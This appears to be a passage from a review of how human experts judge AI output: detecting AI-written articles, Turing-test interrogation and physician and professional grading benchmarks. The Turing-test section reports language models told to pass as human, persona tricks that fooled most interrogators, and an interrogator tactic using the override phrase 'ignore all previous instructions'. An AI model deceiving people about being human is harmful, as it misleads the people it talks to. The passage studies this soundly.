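| Majority vote | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (0) | 100 (0) |

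After three batches, Annotators 3 and 5 had each caught 84 of 90 AI articles and wrongly flagged two of 90 human ones. When the model changed to o1-pro, Annotator 5 still caught 28 of every 30 AI articles, while Annotator 3 caught five of the 30 plain ones and none of the disguised ones.

Annotator 3 had come to treat informal writing as a sign of a human author, and o1-pro often wrote informally. Two-thirds of this reader's explanations for the plain o1-pro articles mentioned formality, while none did in the previous two batches. The collapse in Annotator 3's ability to detect AI-written articles could not have been predicted from the earlier scores. Annotator 3 still recognised human articles almost perfectly, so an evaluator who checked only for human articles mislabelled as AI-written would have missed the problem.

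Annotator 2 had similar but milder trouble. On the Claude batch, this annotator's hit rate fell to 80% and false alarms rose to 30%, for a d′ of about 1.4. Annotator 2 relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude, which tends to use different words from ChatGPT. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the drop, because three other experts who had never used Claude caught at least 97% of its articles.

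A reader's track record therefore applies only to the models it was earned on. A recheck can be small. Suppose an evaluator slips five articles known to come from the new model into a reader's work and flags the reader if they miss three or more. At the old hit rate of 93%, Annotator 3 would have been flagged about 0.3% of the time. At the new rate of 17%, the chance is about 96%.

### When five votes beat one

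The majority verdict survived Annotator 3's collapse. To see how much of this was luck, we can ask how often the vote would have failed if the readers had made their mistakes independently. In the disguised batch Annotator 3 missed everything and Annotator 4 missed nothing, so the vote fails on an AI article if at least two of the other three miss it. Their miss rates were 10%, 13.3% and 6.7%:

(0.100 × 0.133) + (0.100 × 0.067) + (0.133 × 0.067) − 2 × (0.100 × 0.133 × 0.067) ≈ 0.027

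Over 30 articles, that comes to about 0.8 expected errors. The same calculation for every batch, including false alarms, gives a total of about 1.3, and the vote actually made one error. If the readers' mistakes had overlapped as much as possible given their scores, the vote would have been wrong on 17 articles. Their errors were evidently close to independent.

The experts' explanations suggest why. Annotator 1 noticed the names that models often give invented people, Annotator 4 looked at how an article flowed and how specific its details were, and Annotator 5 checked whether the quotations sounded natural. An article that looked human in one respect usually had signs of AI writing in another. The vote missed one article, written by o1-pro, and the three readers who misjudged it were those who paid most attention to vocabulary and sentence structure.

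Voting fails when too many judges rely on the same cue. If Annotator 4 had also trusted informal writing and missed every disguised article, the vote would have succeeded only when the other three all caught the article, and its hit rate would have dropped from 100% to about 73%. With a third such reader, it would have been zero. An evaluator assembling a panel should therefore prefer readers who make different mistakes over readers chosen on scores alone, and should recheck those mistakes whenever the model changes.

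Majority voting also helps little when individual readers have little skill. If five readers had the non-experts' average rates and made independent errors, their majority vote would flag 62% of AI articles and 55% of human ones, a d′ of only 0.2.

The panel raised no false alarms on 150 human articles, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 2%. Half the texts in the study's batches were by AI. In many real collections AI texts are a small minority, so false alarms make up a larger share of the texts flagged. Annotator 1 had an overall hit rate of 96.7% and a false-alarm rate of 6.7%. If 50 of 1,000 student essays were by AI, an annotator with those rates would correctly flag about 48 of them and wrongly flag about 64 of the other 950.

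### Writing the skill down

The experts could explain much of what they noticed. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, and originality in 24%. Russell and colleagues also paid each expert to list the clues they looked for, and compiled the lists into a guide with explanations and examples. They gave the guide to two language models, GPT-4o and o1, and asked them to judge the same 300 articles. Developers build other automated graders from expert interviews in a similar way.

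The guide helped GPT-4o detect ordinary o1-pro articles. The model caught 57% of them with a simple prompt, and 87% when it had the guide and explained its reasoning. The human panel caught all 30 of the disguised articles, but GPT-4o caught two without the guide and one with it, and o1 caught six without the guide and none with it.

One interpretation is that the experts used cues that they couldn't list and that the guide left out. The disguised articles were a hard test of this, because the researchers had used the same guide to produce them, which probably weakened any cue it contained. The experts succeeded anyway. However, the missing cues need not have been tacit in a strong sense. When the experts explained their judgements of these articles, they mostly cited the same kinds of clue as before, along with at least one habit they noticed while reading, in how the articles referred to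 people. Like the neonatal nurses, they could describe some of what they knew when looking at a particular case.

The other interpretation is that the guide was adequate but the models could not use it. With the guide, GPT-4o labelled texts as AI somewhat more often, while o1 did so much less often. o1's hit rate on the Claude articles fell from 67% to 30%, and it stopped flagging human articles. A reader who understood the guide should not have started missing so many easy cases.

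In a later study, *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 72 models the same short prompt, with no guide, and asked whether a person or an AI had written each document. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o was 55% accurate and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was 94% accurate. GPT-4o was bad at this task, so its failure with the guide is weak evidence that the guide was incomplete.

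Fable's success doesn't show that the guide was complete either, since Fable never saw it. A model may recognize AI text through patterns that are as hard to write down as the ones human readers use. In *Show, Don't TELL*, Creo and Ranganath (2026) first trained a model on written explanations of what makes a text look human or AI, including comments from the five experts' study. At that stage its AUC was 0.638, where 0.5 is guessing. After further training on texts labeled only as human or AI, the AUC rose to 0.927. This is weak evidence that examples teach a model more than explanations do, because the first stage was small and meant mainly to teach the format, and another model had written most of the explanations.

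*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which training raised readers' accuracy at recognising GPT-3 text only to about 55%. According to Milička and colleagues, that experiment compared three kinds of brief training, and only the one based on examples had a significant effect.

I suspect that both interpretations are partly right, and that the guide's failure is better evidence about the models of early 2025 than about tacit knowledge. Biederman and Shiffrar tried their sheet on novices, but Russell and colleagues did not try the guide on the four non-experts. Doing so would have helped to decide between the two interpretations. Comparing a 2026 model's verdicts on the disguised articles with and without the guide would also help.

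Experts' explanations can also show an evaluator where the experts' skill is likely to fail, even when they do not transfer that skill to others. Annotator 3's comments about informality and Annotator 2's reliance on vocabulary fit the articles that each of them misjudged.

### Newer models and better detectors

The five experts were last tested on o1-pro, which OpenAI released in December 2024. Most later tests have used lay readers or software, so the evidence on whether such experts can recognise text from newer models is indirect.

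Some AI-written text comes from fine-tuned models, which have had extra training on a particular kind of writing. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, asked 250 online workers to tell tweets by people from tweets by GPT-4o. The workers were right 61.2% of the time when the AI tweets came from the ordinary model and 53.9% when they came from a fine-tuned version. The accuracy of GPTZero, a commercial detector, fell from 94.5% to 49.4%. Detection was harder for the workers than for the five experts because the workers were lay readers and the texts were very short.

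In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 people from graduate creative-writing programs compared short passages by trained writers with passages by AI, both imitating well-known authors. They strongly preferred the human writing when the AI had only been prompted, but slightly preferred the AI's writing when it had been fine-tuned on an author's complete works. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a similar reversal. Expert judges chose the human passage in 82.7% of comparisons with prompted AI, but chose the AI passage in 62% after fine-tuning.

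These preferences do not measure whether readers recognised AI-written text, since a reader can recognise it and still like it. But Pangram, the commercial detector that had matched the five experts, flagged 97% of the prompted passages in the 2025 study and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the trained readers tended to dislike the passages Pangram scored as most obviously AI. Fine-tuning removed many of the clichés that had bothered them, and may well have removed much of what an expert reader would notice.

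The best detectors are now extremely accurate on ordinary AI text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) reports that Pangram produced almost no false positives or false negatives on medium-length and long passages. In a much larger test by Desai and colleagues, Pangram caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 human documents in English. One author of the larger study works at Pangram, but the documents came from public datasets.

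Detectors can also fail as Annotator 3 did. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) reports that, shortly after GPT-5.4's release, Pangram classified 66% of the model's scientific abstracts as fully human, while making no mistakes on the human abstracts. Pangram did much better after an update in May 2026, presumably because the company had trained it on the new model's output. In October, *SnapJudge* (2026) reported that a later version labeled at most a quarter of math-heavy passages by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as AI or mixed. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial detectors in 2026. The Decoder reports that they caught plain AI text almost perfectly but missed up to a fifth of texts in which a model copied a particular author's style.

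It is also becoming harder to find texts known to be human-written for testing readers or models. Russell and colleagues took their human articles from reputable publications, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and acknowledged that some might contain AI edits. When Desai and colleagues tested models on 1,000 news articles from late 2026, they had no independent record of who wrote them, so they compared the models' answers with Pangram's labels, which measures agreement rather than accuracy. Evaluators who want to test readers on current writing will increasingly have to commission it and watch it being written.

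Software is now clearly better than people for routine screening of ordinary text. The five-person panel cost about $14 an article. Desai and colleagues estimate that Pangram costs about 38 cents a document and that GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model that performs about as well, costs about 3 cents. Nobody has tested a human panel on enough human-written articles to show a false-alarm rate as low as Pangram's.

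Expert readers are still most useful for text from a new model, or an unusual kind of writing, that detectors can't yet reliably detect. Four of the five experts could recognise o1-pro's articles the first time they saw them, when GPTZero detected 77% of its ordinary articles and 47% of its disguised ones. Whether such readers would do as well with a model from 2026 is an open question, but testing it would be inexpensive, since Russell and colleagues paid each reader about $170 for a batch of 60 articles.

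## Interrogators in Turing tests

An interrogator in a Turing test can ask questions, unlike someone reading a finished text. In the version Alan Turing proposed in 1950, the interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine. Both try to seem human, and the interrogator has to say which one is the person. If interrogators do no better than chance, the machine passes.

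This three-party test is harder for the machine than the version with a single witness, because the interrogator can compare two witnesses directly and knows that exactly one of them is a machine. But a machine can pass because it is convincing, because the interrogators judge poorly, or because the human witnesses made little effort to seem human.

### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, March 2025) reported that two language models had passed the three-party test. The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), added a longer test.

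The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. Rounds lasted up to five minutes, and a typical conversation had only eight messages.

All the language models were told to convince the interrogator that they were human, and were given some background such as recent news. In some games they were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a weak baseline. The table gives each machine's win rate, meaning how often the interrogator picked it as the human.

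| Machine | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

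The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, but results also depended on the interrogators. LLaMa with the persona beat the human witnesses among Prolific users but not among students, who could ask each other about campus life. Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. By that rule, GPT-4.5 without a persona failed with the students but passed with the Prolific users, where it won 42% of 76 games. A machine can pass more easily under this rule if the interrogators are weaker or there are fewer games.

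Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences, possibly because models are trained on so much text about both. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre or tried a jailbreak, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few interrogators used either tactic, and Jones and Bergen could not tell whether the tactics improved accuracy or skilled interrogators happened to choose them, a question that assigning tactics at random would settle.

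Many interrogators gave a gut feeling as their reason, such as "I don't know why, it feels right". A gut feeling alone doesn't count as tacit judgment, because interrogators as a group were wrong about GPT-4.5 far more often than right.

### What ELIZA's score reveals

ELIZA is a known-answer item for interrogators. Anyone paying attention should be able to tell it from a person, so if interrogators can't, their verdicts on better machines mean little. A simple score for any such game is

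score = (right verdicts − wrong verdicts) / all verdicts

A perfect interrogator scores 1 and one who guesses scores 0. Against ELIZA, interrogators were right 102 times and wrong 31 times, for a score of 0.53. If every error was an unlucky guess, there were about as many lucky guesses, so the interrogators recognized ELIZA in about 53% of games and guessed in the other 47%.

This much guessing makes LLaMa's overall win rate of 56% hard to interpret. Guessing pulls every machine's win rate toward 50%, so a rate near 50% could come from a good imitation or from inattentive interrogators.

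But it can't explain GPT-4.5's 73%. If interrogators had guessed in 47% of those games as well, they would have had to pick GPT-4.5 in about 93% of the rest. Their score against it was −0.46, almost as far from zero as their score against ELIZA. They evidently noticed a difference between GPT-4.5 and the human witnesses but drew the wrong conclusion. Jones and Bergen suggest that the model fit interrogators' idea of a person better than many real people did. An error this consistent may be easier to correct than a failure to notice any difference, perhaps with the kind of feedback that helped the Czech readers.

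ELIZA is an imperfect control. Some interrogators judged it to be the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic for an AI, so they were reasoning from what they knew of modern chatbots rather than guessing. The other control, GPT-4o without a persona, is a test of whether interrogators can recognize a modern model, and they did so in 79% of games. Neither control shows that they could recognize a modern model whose usual style was hidden. A better set of controls would include several machines between ELIZA and the model under test, each with a known weakness.

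### Longer tests and better-motivated interrogators

*The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) argues that tests like Jones and Bergen's are too easy for a machine to pass, and calls for longer conversations and experienced interrogators. About a quarter of Jones and Bergen's interrogators failed to identify ELIZA, which the paper treats as a sign that the test itself was faulty. It also objects that participants switched between roles, took no quiz on the instructions and earned no bonus for being right.

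Their own test fixed some of these problems. Participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, each had one role and had to pass a short quiz. The interrogator and the human witness both earned an extra 50 cents if the interrogator chose correctly. After five minutes, 27 of 29 interrogators correctly identified the model when it had no persona, and 22 of 31 did when it had one.

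These results are better than those of Jones and Bergen's interrogators, but the model was Llama 3.2 1B, which has about one four-hundredth as many parameters as the LLaMa model in Jones and Bergen's study. The interrogators were not experts, and the conversations were no longer than Jones and Bergen allowed. Rahimov and colleagues also ran a two-minute test with a single witness, in which accuracy was much lower, at 68% without a persona and 44% with one. But the witness in that test was always a machine, so an interrogator who answered "AI" every time would have scored 100%. The comparison therefore can't show how much the second witness, the extra time or the bonus helped.

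The evidence on interrogation time is better. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, set no time limit, and 36 of 37 interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine, after an average of 14 minutes. As a benchmark, they also ran the game Turing used to introduce his test, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Only 16 of 37 interrogators identified the man, even though they took 24 minutes on average.

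Rahimov and colleagues attribute the high detection rate to the extra time. But Temtsin and colleagues found that the length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator was right. Jones and Bergen later made 205 people from Prolific question witnesses for a full 15 minutes. These interrogators identified ELIZA as a machine in 83% of games, up from 73% among the earlier Prolific users, but still did no better than chance against LLaMa and GPT-5 with the persona.

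Both studies gave interrogators about a quarter of an hour, so the gap is more likely due to the model and its instructions than to the time allowed. GPT-4-Turbo was an older model and had instructions to answer in formal language, in at most two sentences, with frequent grammatical errors, whereas Jones and Bergen's persona used slang.

The case for keeping ordinary interrogators is that they are the people a machine would deceive. In UC San Diego's press release about the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones warns people to be much less confident that a stranger online is human, and Bergen mentions bots that could talk people into sharing their social security numbers. To learn how often such a bot would succeed, an evaluator needs interrogators who resemble its targets, including inattentive ones. Turing specified in 1952 that the interrogator should not be an expert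 about machines.

This is a good defense of the result as a measure of deception, but it doesn't help establish whether a capable interrogator could still tell the machine from a person. An evaluator has to choose which of the two to measure before recruiting interrogators, because training them would improve the second measurement but spoil the first.

### Collins's Imitation Game

The sociologist Harry Collins adapted the Turing test to find out whether one person can pass as a member of another's field. He had spent years among gravitational-wave physicists and could discuss their work with them, although he couldn't do the calculations or build the apparatus. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call this *interactional expertise*, an understanding of a field acquired by talking with its practitioners, without doing the work. They argue that it is possible because a field's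 spoken language carries much of its tacit knowledge.

In Collins's Imitation Game, a practitioner questions another practitioner and an outsider who is pretending to be one. *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (Collins, 2016) describes a game in which Collins played the outsider. A gravitational-wave physicist sent seven technical questions to him and to another physicist in the field. Nine more physicists from the field then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven could not tell which, and two thought Collins was the physicist. If the score is right guesses minus wrong guesses, divided by the number of judges, theirs was (0 − 2) / 9, or about −0.22.

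The rules banned mathematical questions. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* objects that a mathematical problem would have exposed the sociologist at once. Collins and Evans replied that physicists don't use mathematics when they talk in meetings or referee papers. Even if that is right, Collins passed only as someone who could talk about the field. The first game also had no weak baseline like ELIZA, so the seven questions may have been too easy to expose even a bad impostor.

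Collins made that comparison in 2015, in a second game he describes in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016). Nine people answered eight new questions: three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, two social scientists who knew his work, and Collins. Several kinds of marker then gave each answer one to four points without knowing who wrote it. The table shows the average totals, out of 32.

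| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Other physicists in the department | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

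The gravitational-wave physicists scored their own colleagues eight points higher than they scored the other physicists in the department. The social scientists with no connection to the field gave everyone about the same score. With only these judges, Collins might have concluded that all nine people understood gravitational waves equally well. The judge must therefore belong to the field, because someone who doesn't know what a good answer looks like can't notice when one is missing.

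General training in physics was not enough to separate the specialists from the rest. Two physicists from another university also marked the answers, and one of them gave the four groups 19, 18, 19 and 17. Collins and the social scientists who knew his work could identify the specialists, even though none of them were physicists. A judge seems to need long contact with the people who do the work more than a degree or a job title. The exact gaps are uncertain because there were so few markers of each kind.

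A judge's knowledge can also go out of date. On a question about why a detector might be built underground, Collins thought the physicists were wrong. After many inquiries, he learned that his own answer had been correct ten years earlier. Physicists had since found that changes in air density mattered less than tiny ripples in the ground.

Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, adapted the game to calculate d′. Blind and sighted people described how they would cross a street, once honestly and once pretending to belong to the other group. Judges read one description at a time and said whether it was genuine. The judges were blind people, sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around, and sighted people with little contact with blind people. Arsal and colleagues concluded that people can acquire a group's tacit knowledge through immersion in it. The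 same design could compare how well AI researchers, heavy chatbot users and everyone else judge a machine's answers.

### Looking for skilled interrogators

It is still unclear whether experts could identify the models that fooled other interrogators. None of these Turing tests selected interrogators for skill, and Temtsin and colleagues excluded computer science students and staff. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted accuracy. They propose recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying for correct answers and letting interrogators practice with feedback.

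Their data can't rule out that a few participants were already very good at telling the model from a human. Each interrogator met GPT-4.5 with the persona at most once, so no one's individual accuracy against it could be measured. Russell and colleagues could identify their five expert readers only because each had judged dozens of articles. An average over hundreds of interrogators with one game each would hide a few such experts.

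Finding expert interrogators would take repeated games against the same model. Someone who guesses has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting at least 18 of 20 games right, so a few hundred candidates would be unlikely to produce even one such record by luck. Evaluators could then give the successful candidates new games, including some against a model they had not faced before.

A language model could also take the outsider's place in Collins's game, with a practitioner asking the questions and mathematics allowed. Some games should instead use a human outsider who is known to be a poor impostor. If the practitioner can't identify that person either, the model's success is only weak evidence of expertise in the field.

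## Physicians and professionals grading AI work

HealthBench and GDPval, two prominent evaluations of AI on professional work, use experts' verdicts as the standard because there is no record of which medical answers are good, or which of two legal memos is better, as there is of who wrote a text. HealthBench breaks the judgment into small written criteria, while in GDPval professionals compare finished pieces of work.

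### Marking answers against criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well language models reply to questions about health. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted part of it for Japan and describe how the scoring works:

1. Physicians write criteria for a good reply to a particular conversation. Each criterion carries points, which are positive for something the reply should contain and negative for an error or a safety risk.
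2. The model under test writes its reply.
3. An automated grader decides whether the reply meets each criterion.
4. The score is the sum of points for the criteria the reply meets, divided by the most points it could have earned.

Suppose a conversation has three criteria, worth +10, +5 and −8. A reply that meets the first and the third earns 2 of a possible 15 points, or 13%.

To check the automated grader, OpenAI also had physicians judge whether replies met certain criteria. They marked each criterion separately as "met" or "not met" and did not rate the reply overall. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77.0% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

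Agreement on 77.5% of cases sounds respectable, but two physicians who each say "met" 77% of the time would often agree by luck:

chance agreement = 0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65

kappa ≈ (0.775 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.36

This kappa is approximate because cases had two to five graders, and a larger group is more likely to include a dissenter. But 94% of the cases had exactly two graders, and counting disagreements pair by pair raises the kappa only to about 0.38.

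In the Japanese study, two physicians independently judged 911 criteria and agreed on 75.6% of them, a slightly lower rate than in HealthBench. Their kappa was 0.51, which implies that they split their verdicts almost evenly between "met" and "not met".

Raw agreement can be higher where kappa is lower. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked five models' answers to the same 200 questions, with a reference answer on the screen. Pairs of physicians agreed on 89.1% of the weakest model's answers and 82.9% of a larger model's, but kappa was lower for the weakest model (0.62 against 0.66) because only about 14% of its answers were correct.

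OpenAI found that its automated grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. This is not a demanding standard, because the kappa between physicians was near 0.36.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas asked how much of the variation in the verdicts comes from the grader and how much from the criterion. They scored each "met" as 1 and each "not met" as 0, then used a statistical model to divide the variation among its sources.

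- The physician accounts for 2.4%. Some physicians are stricter than others, but a physician who is stricter than average by one standard deviation passes only about 7 percentage points fewer cases.
- The criterion accounts for 15.8%. Some criteria are easier to meet than others, whoever is grading.
- The remaining 81.8% is unexplained.

Borgohain and Mariathas treat the unexplained 81.8% as noise, because physicians react differently to particular cases and the same physician may judge differently on another day. But their model has no term for the reply itself, so the 81.8% also includes real differences between replies, such as when every physician agrees that one reply tells the patient to call an ambulance and another does not.

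The kappa gives a rough way to separate differences between replies that both physicians see from disagreement between the physicians. For yes-or-no verdicts, a kappa of 0.36 means that about 36% of the variation is common to two physicians who grade the same case. The criterion accounts for 15.8 percentage points of that, which leaves about 20 for differences between replies. The other 61 or so points of unexplained variation, still most of the total, are disagreement that general strictness does not explain. About a quarter of the unexplained variation is therefore probably signal rather than noise.

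Removing harsh or lenient graders would do very little to reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas dropped the votes of seven outlying physicians, disagreement fell by 0.06 percentage points. Their best model for predicting which cases would cause disagreement used features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion. It had an AUC of 0.58, not far above guessing.

Missing information made a larger difference. In a separate exercise, physicians had labeled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

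| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |

Physicians disagreed about twice as often when the user had left something out or phrased the question ambiguously, but no more than usual when medicine had no settled answer. An evaluator can easily fix unclear questions by adding the missing facts. However, the labels for these cases explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

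However, the missing facts may not be the cause. Conversations that lack facts may call for different criteria, such as whether the reply asked a follow-up question. Criteria about seeking context were the most disputed group, at 30.0%. Physicians could grade the same conversations with and without the missing facts to settle this.

Some of the disagreement may also arise because individual physicians grade inconsistently. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice and repeated their own diagnosis in only 53% of borderline cases. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the unexplained variation comes from such inconsistency.

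### Ranking whole deliverables

GDPval, another OpenAI benchmark, covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, engineers and real estate brokers. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn pieces of their own work into tasks. Each task has a request, often some reference files, and a deliverable the professional produced, such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck.

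Models then attempted the same tasks, and other professionals from the same occupation graded the results for 220 of them. Each grader read the request and the reference files, opened two or more unlabeled deliverables, ranked them and explained the ranking in writing. Each model attempted each task three times and three professionals graded each attempt, for nine comparisons per task. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 study, beat or tied the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

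The work was slow. A comparison took over an hour on average, and professionals who were grading a task for the first time needed 109 minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore also built an automated grader, and measured how well it agreed with people. They scored a verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie:

agreement = 1 − |first verdict − second verdict|

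Two professionals agreed 71% of the time on this measure, and the automated grader agreed with professionals 66% of the time. The five-point gap is proportionally larger after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. If there were no ties and each side won half the comparisons, random verdicts would agree 50% of the time. The professionals would then be 21 points above chance and the automated grader 16, about three-quarters as far.

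The formula also rewards indecision, because a grader who calls every comparison a tie gets at least 50% agreement with anyone, and two such graders agree perfectly. Patwardhan and colleagues say that kappa and alpha are less suitable because the scores are ordered, but Krippendorff's alpha can handle ordered scores.

A ranking also doesn't show how bad the losing work was, so the headline score counts every loss the same. When other professionals reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. In about 29% of ratings they judged it bad or catastrophic, and in 23% they judged it better than the human's.

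Patwardhan and colleagues admit that the blinding was imperfect. They removed model names from the files but left the style and content alone. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders who recognized a model may have marked its work down, or up if they admired the model. Asking graders afterwards to guess who made each deliverable would show how often recognition could have affected their rankings, but not whether it did. Poor work may also be easier to recognize as a machine's. It would be better to rewrite some deliverables in a neutral style without changing their substance, and see whether their win rates change.

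GDPval leaves out tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge. Its grading may still depend on such knowledge, because the professionals considered structure, style and relevance as well as correctness.

### What narrow criteria leave out

Experts can agree almost perfectly if the questions are narrow enough. Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, describe a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks involving drawings, scans, maps and charts. An expert wrote a rubric for each task, with an average of 71 criteria. For 50 of the tasks, three experts judged the work against the more heavily weighted criteria without knowing which model had done it.

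The judges agreed 99.8% of the time. They marked about 30% of the criteria as failed and had a multi-rater kappa of 0.996, so a lopsided pass rate does not explain the agreement. Singh and colleagues expected this result because the criteria specify objective checks, such as a computed value within a stated tolerance or a required field in a form.

Most of the expert judgment went into choosing which values and fields to check, before grading began. The 99.8% figure measures only how consistently people apply the finished rubric, not whether two experts would have written the same rubric or whether a deliverable that satisfies it is fit to use.

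Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested what medical rubrics miss. They took a language model's answers to questions from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks and had another model insert one clinical error into each. The errors came from a list of 13 types, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and advice to wait when the patient needed urgent care. An automated grader then scored each original and altered answer with the benchmark's own rubric.

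On all three benchmarks, the original and altered answers most often tied. In one example, a hundredfold increase in a dose left the score practically unchanged. HealthBench's rubrics did best, but they ranked the original above the altered answer only 60% of the time, counting each tie as half, compared with 50% for guessing.

Rubrics often caught a wrong treatment or a failure to send the patient to a doctor, because a criterion named the right action. They rarely caught a wrong dose or numerical threshold, because the rubric's author would have had to anticipate the number. Two other automated graders produced the same overall pattern, so most of the fault seems to lie in the rubrics. But Farrow and colleagues did not ask physicians to apply the rubrics. A physician who noticed a lethal dose might have failed the answer on a loosely related criterion or told the evaluator.

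Adding criteria for known types of error helped but also caused false alarms. With a criterion about fabricated evidence, the grader caught 91% of the invented studies, but it also flagged many real ones, especially those published after its training data ended.

Deciding whether an error matters also takes judgment. Twelve clinical reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined 117 pairs of answers, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of reviews they said the error could change the diagnosis or treatment, but they agreed on only 69.2% of the pairs. At that base rate, chance alone would produce almost as much agreement (kappa is about 0.03). Excluding four disputed types of error, such as overconfidence and unnecessary urgency, raised agreement to 84%. The reviewers agreed strongly about dosage errors, which the rubrics were especially bad at catching.

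| What the experts had to decide | Source | Raw agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the work pass this objective check? | Singh and colleagues | 99.8% | 0.996 |
| Is this clinical answer correct, given a reference answer? | Philipp and colleagues | 84.1% | 0.61 |
| Does this reply meet a physician's criterion? | Borgohain and Mariathas | 77.5% | about 0.36 |
| Does this reply meet a criterion adapted for Japan? | Hisada and colleagues | 75.6% | 0.51 |
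| Which deliverable is better? | Patwardhan and colleagues | 71% | not reported |
| Could this error change diagnosis or treatment? | Farrow and colleagues | 69.2% | about 0.03 |

The studies used different experts and materials, so small differences in the table mean little. But agreement was highest where the experts had the least left to decide. An evaluator can always raise agreement by asking experts to judge less. If the rubric only asked whether a reply was in English, experts would agree almost perfectly, but their grades would not measure the reply's medical quality.

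Coarser scales have a similar effect. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, points out that coarser labels raise agreement partly by discarding information. Letting judges abstain can also raise agreement. In the German study, the typical physician declined to judge about 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% of answers to the hardest, and the agreement figures exclude those answers. Physicians should abstain when they lack the knowledge to judge, but evaluators should report the abstention rate.

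### Rubric or overall verdict

Adding up points can also hide an error that should be decisive. Nagl describes a Polish study of an exam for a board that hears appeals about public contracts. An automated grader that had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three model-written judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The exam committee had given them between 8 and 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Human examiners can fail an answer for one such error, but a grader that adds up points can do so only if the rubric's author planned for it.

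*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics with overall verdicts. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good or intermediate work for 30 legal tasks, so they knew the intended ranking. Fifty-one practicing lawyers then graded the work, alternating between tasks where they filled in an expert-written rubric and tasks where they chose the better of two versions.

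| | Rubric | Direct comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended better version came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Correlation of pooled ranking with intended order | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

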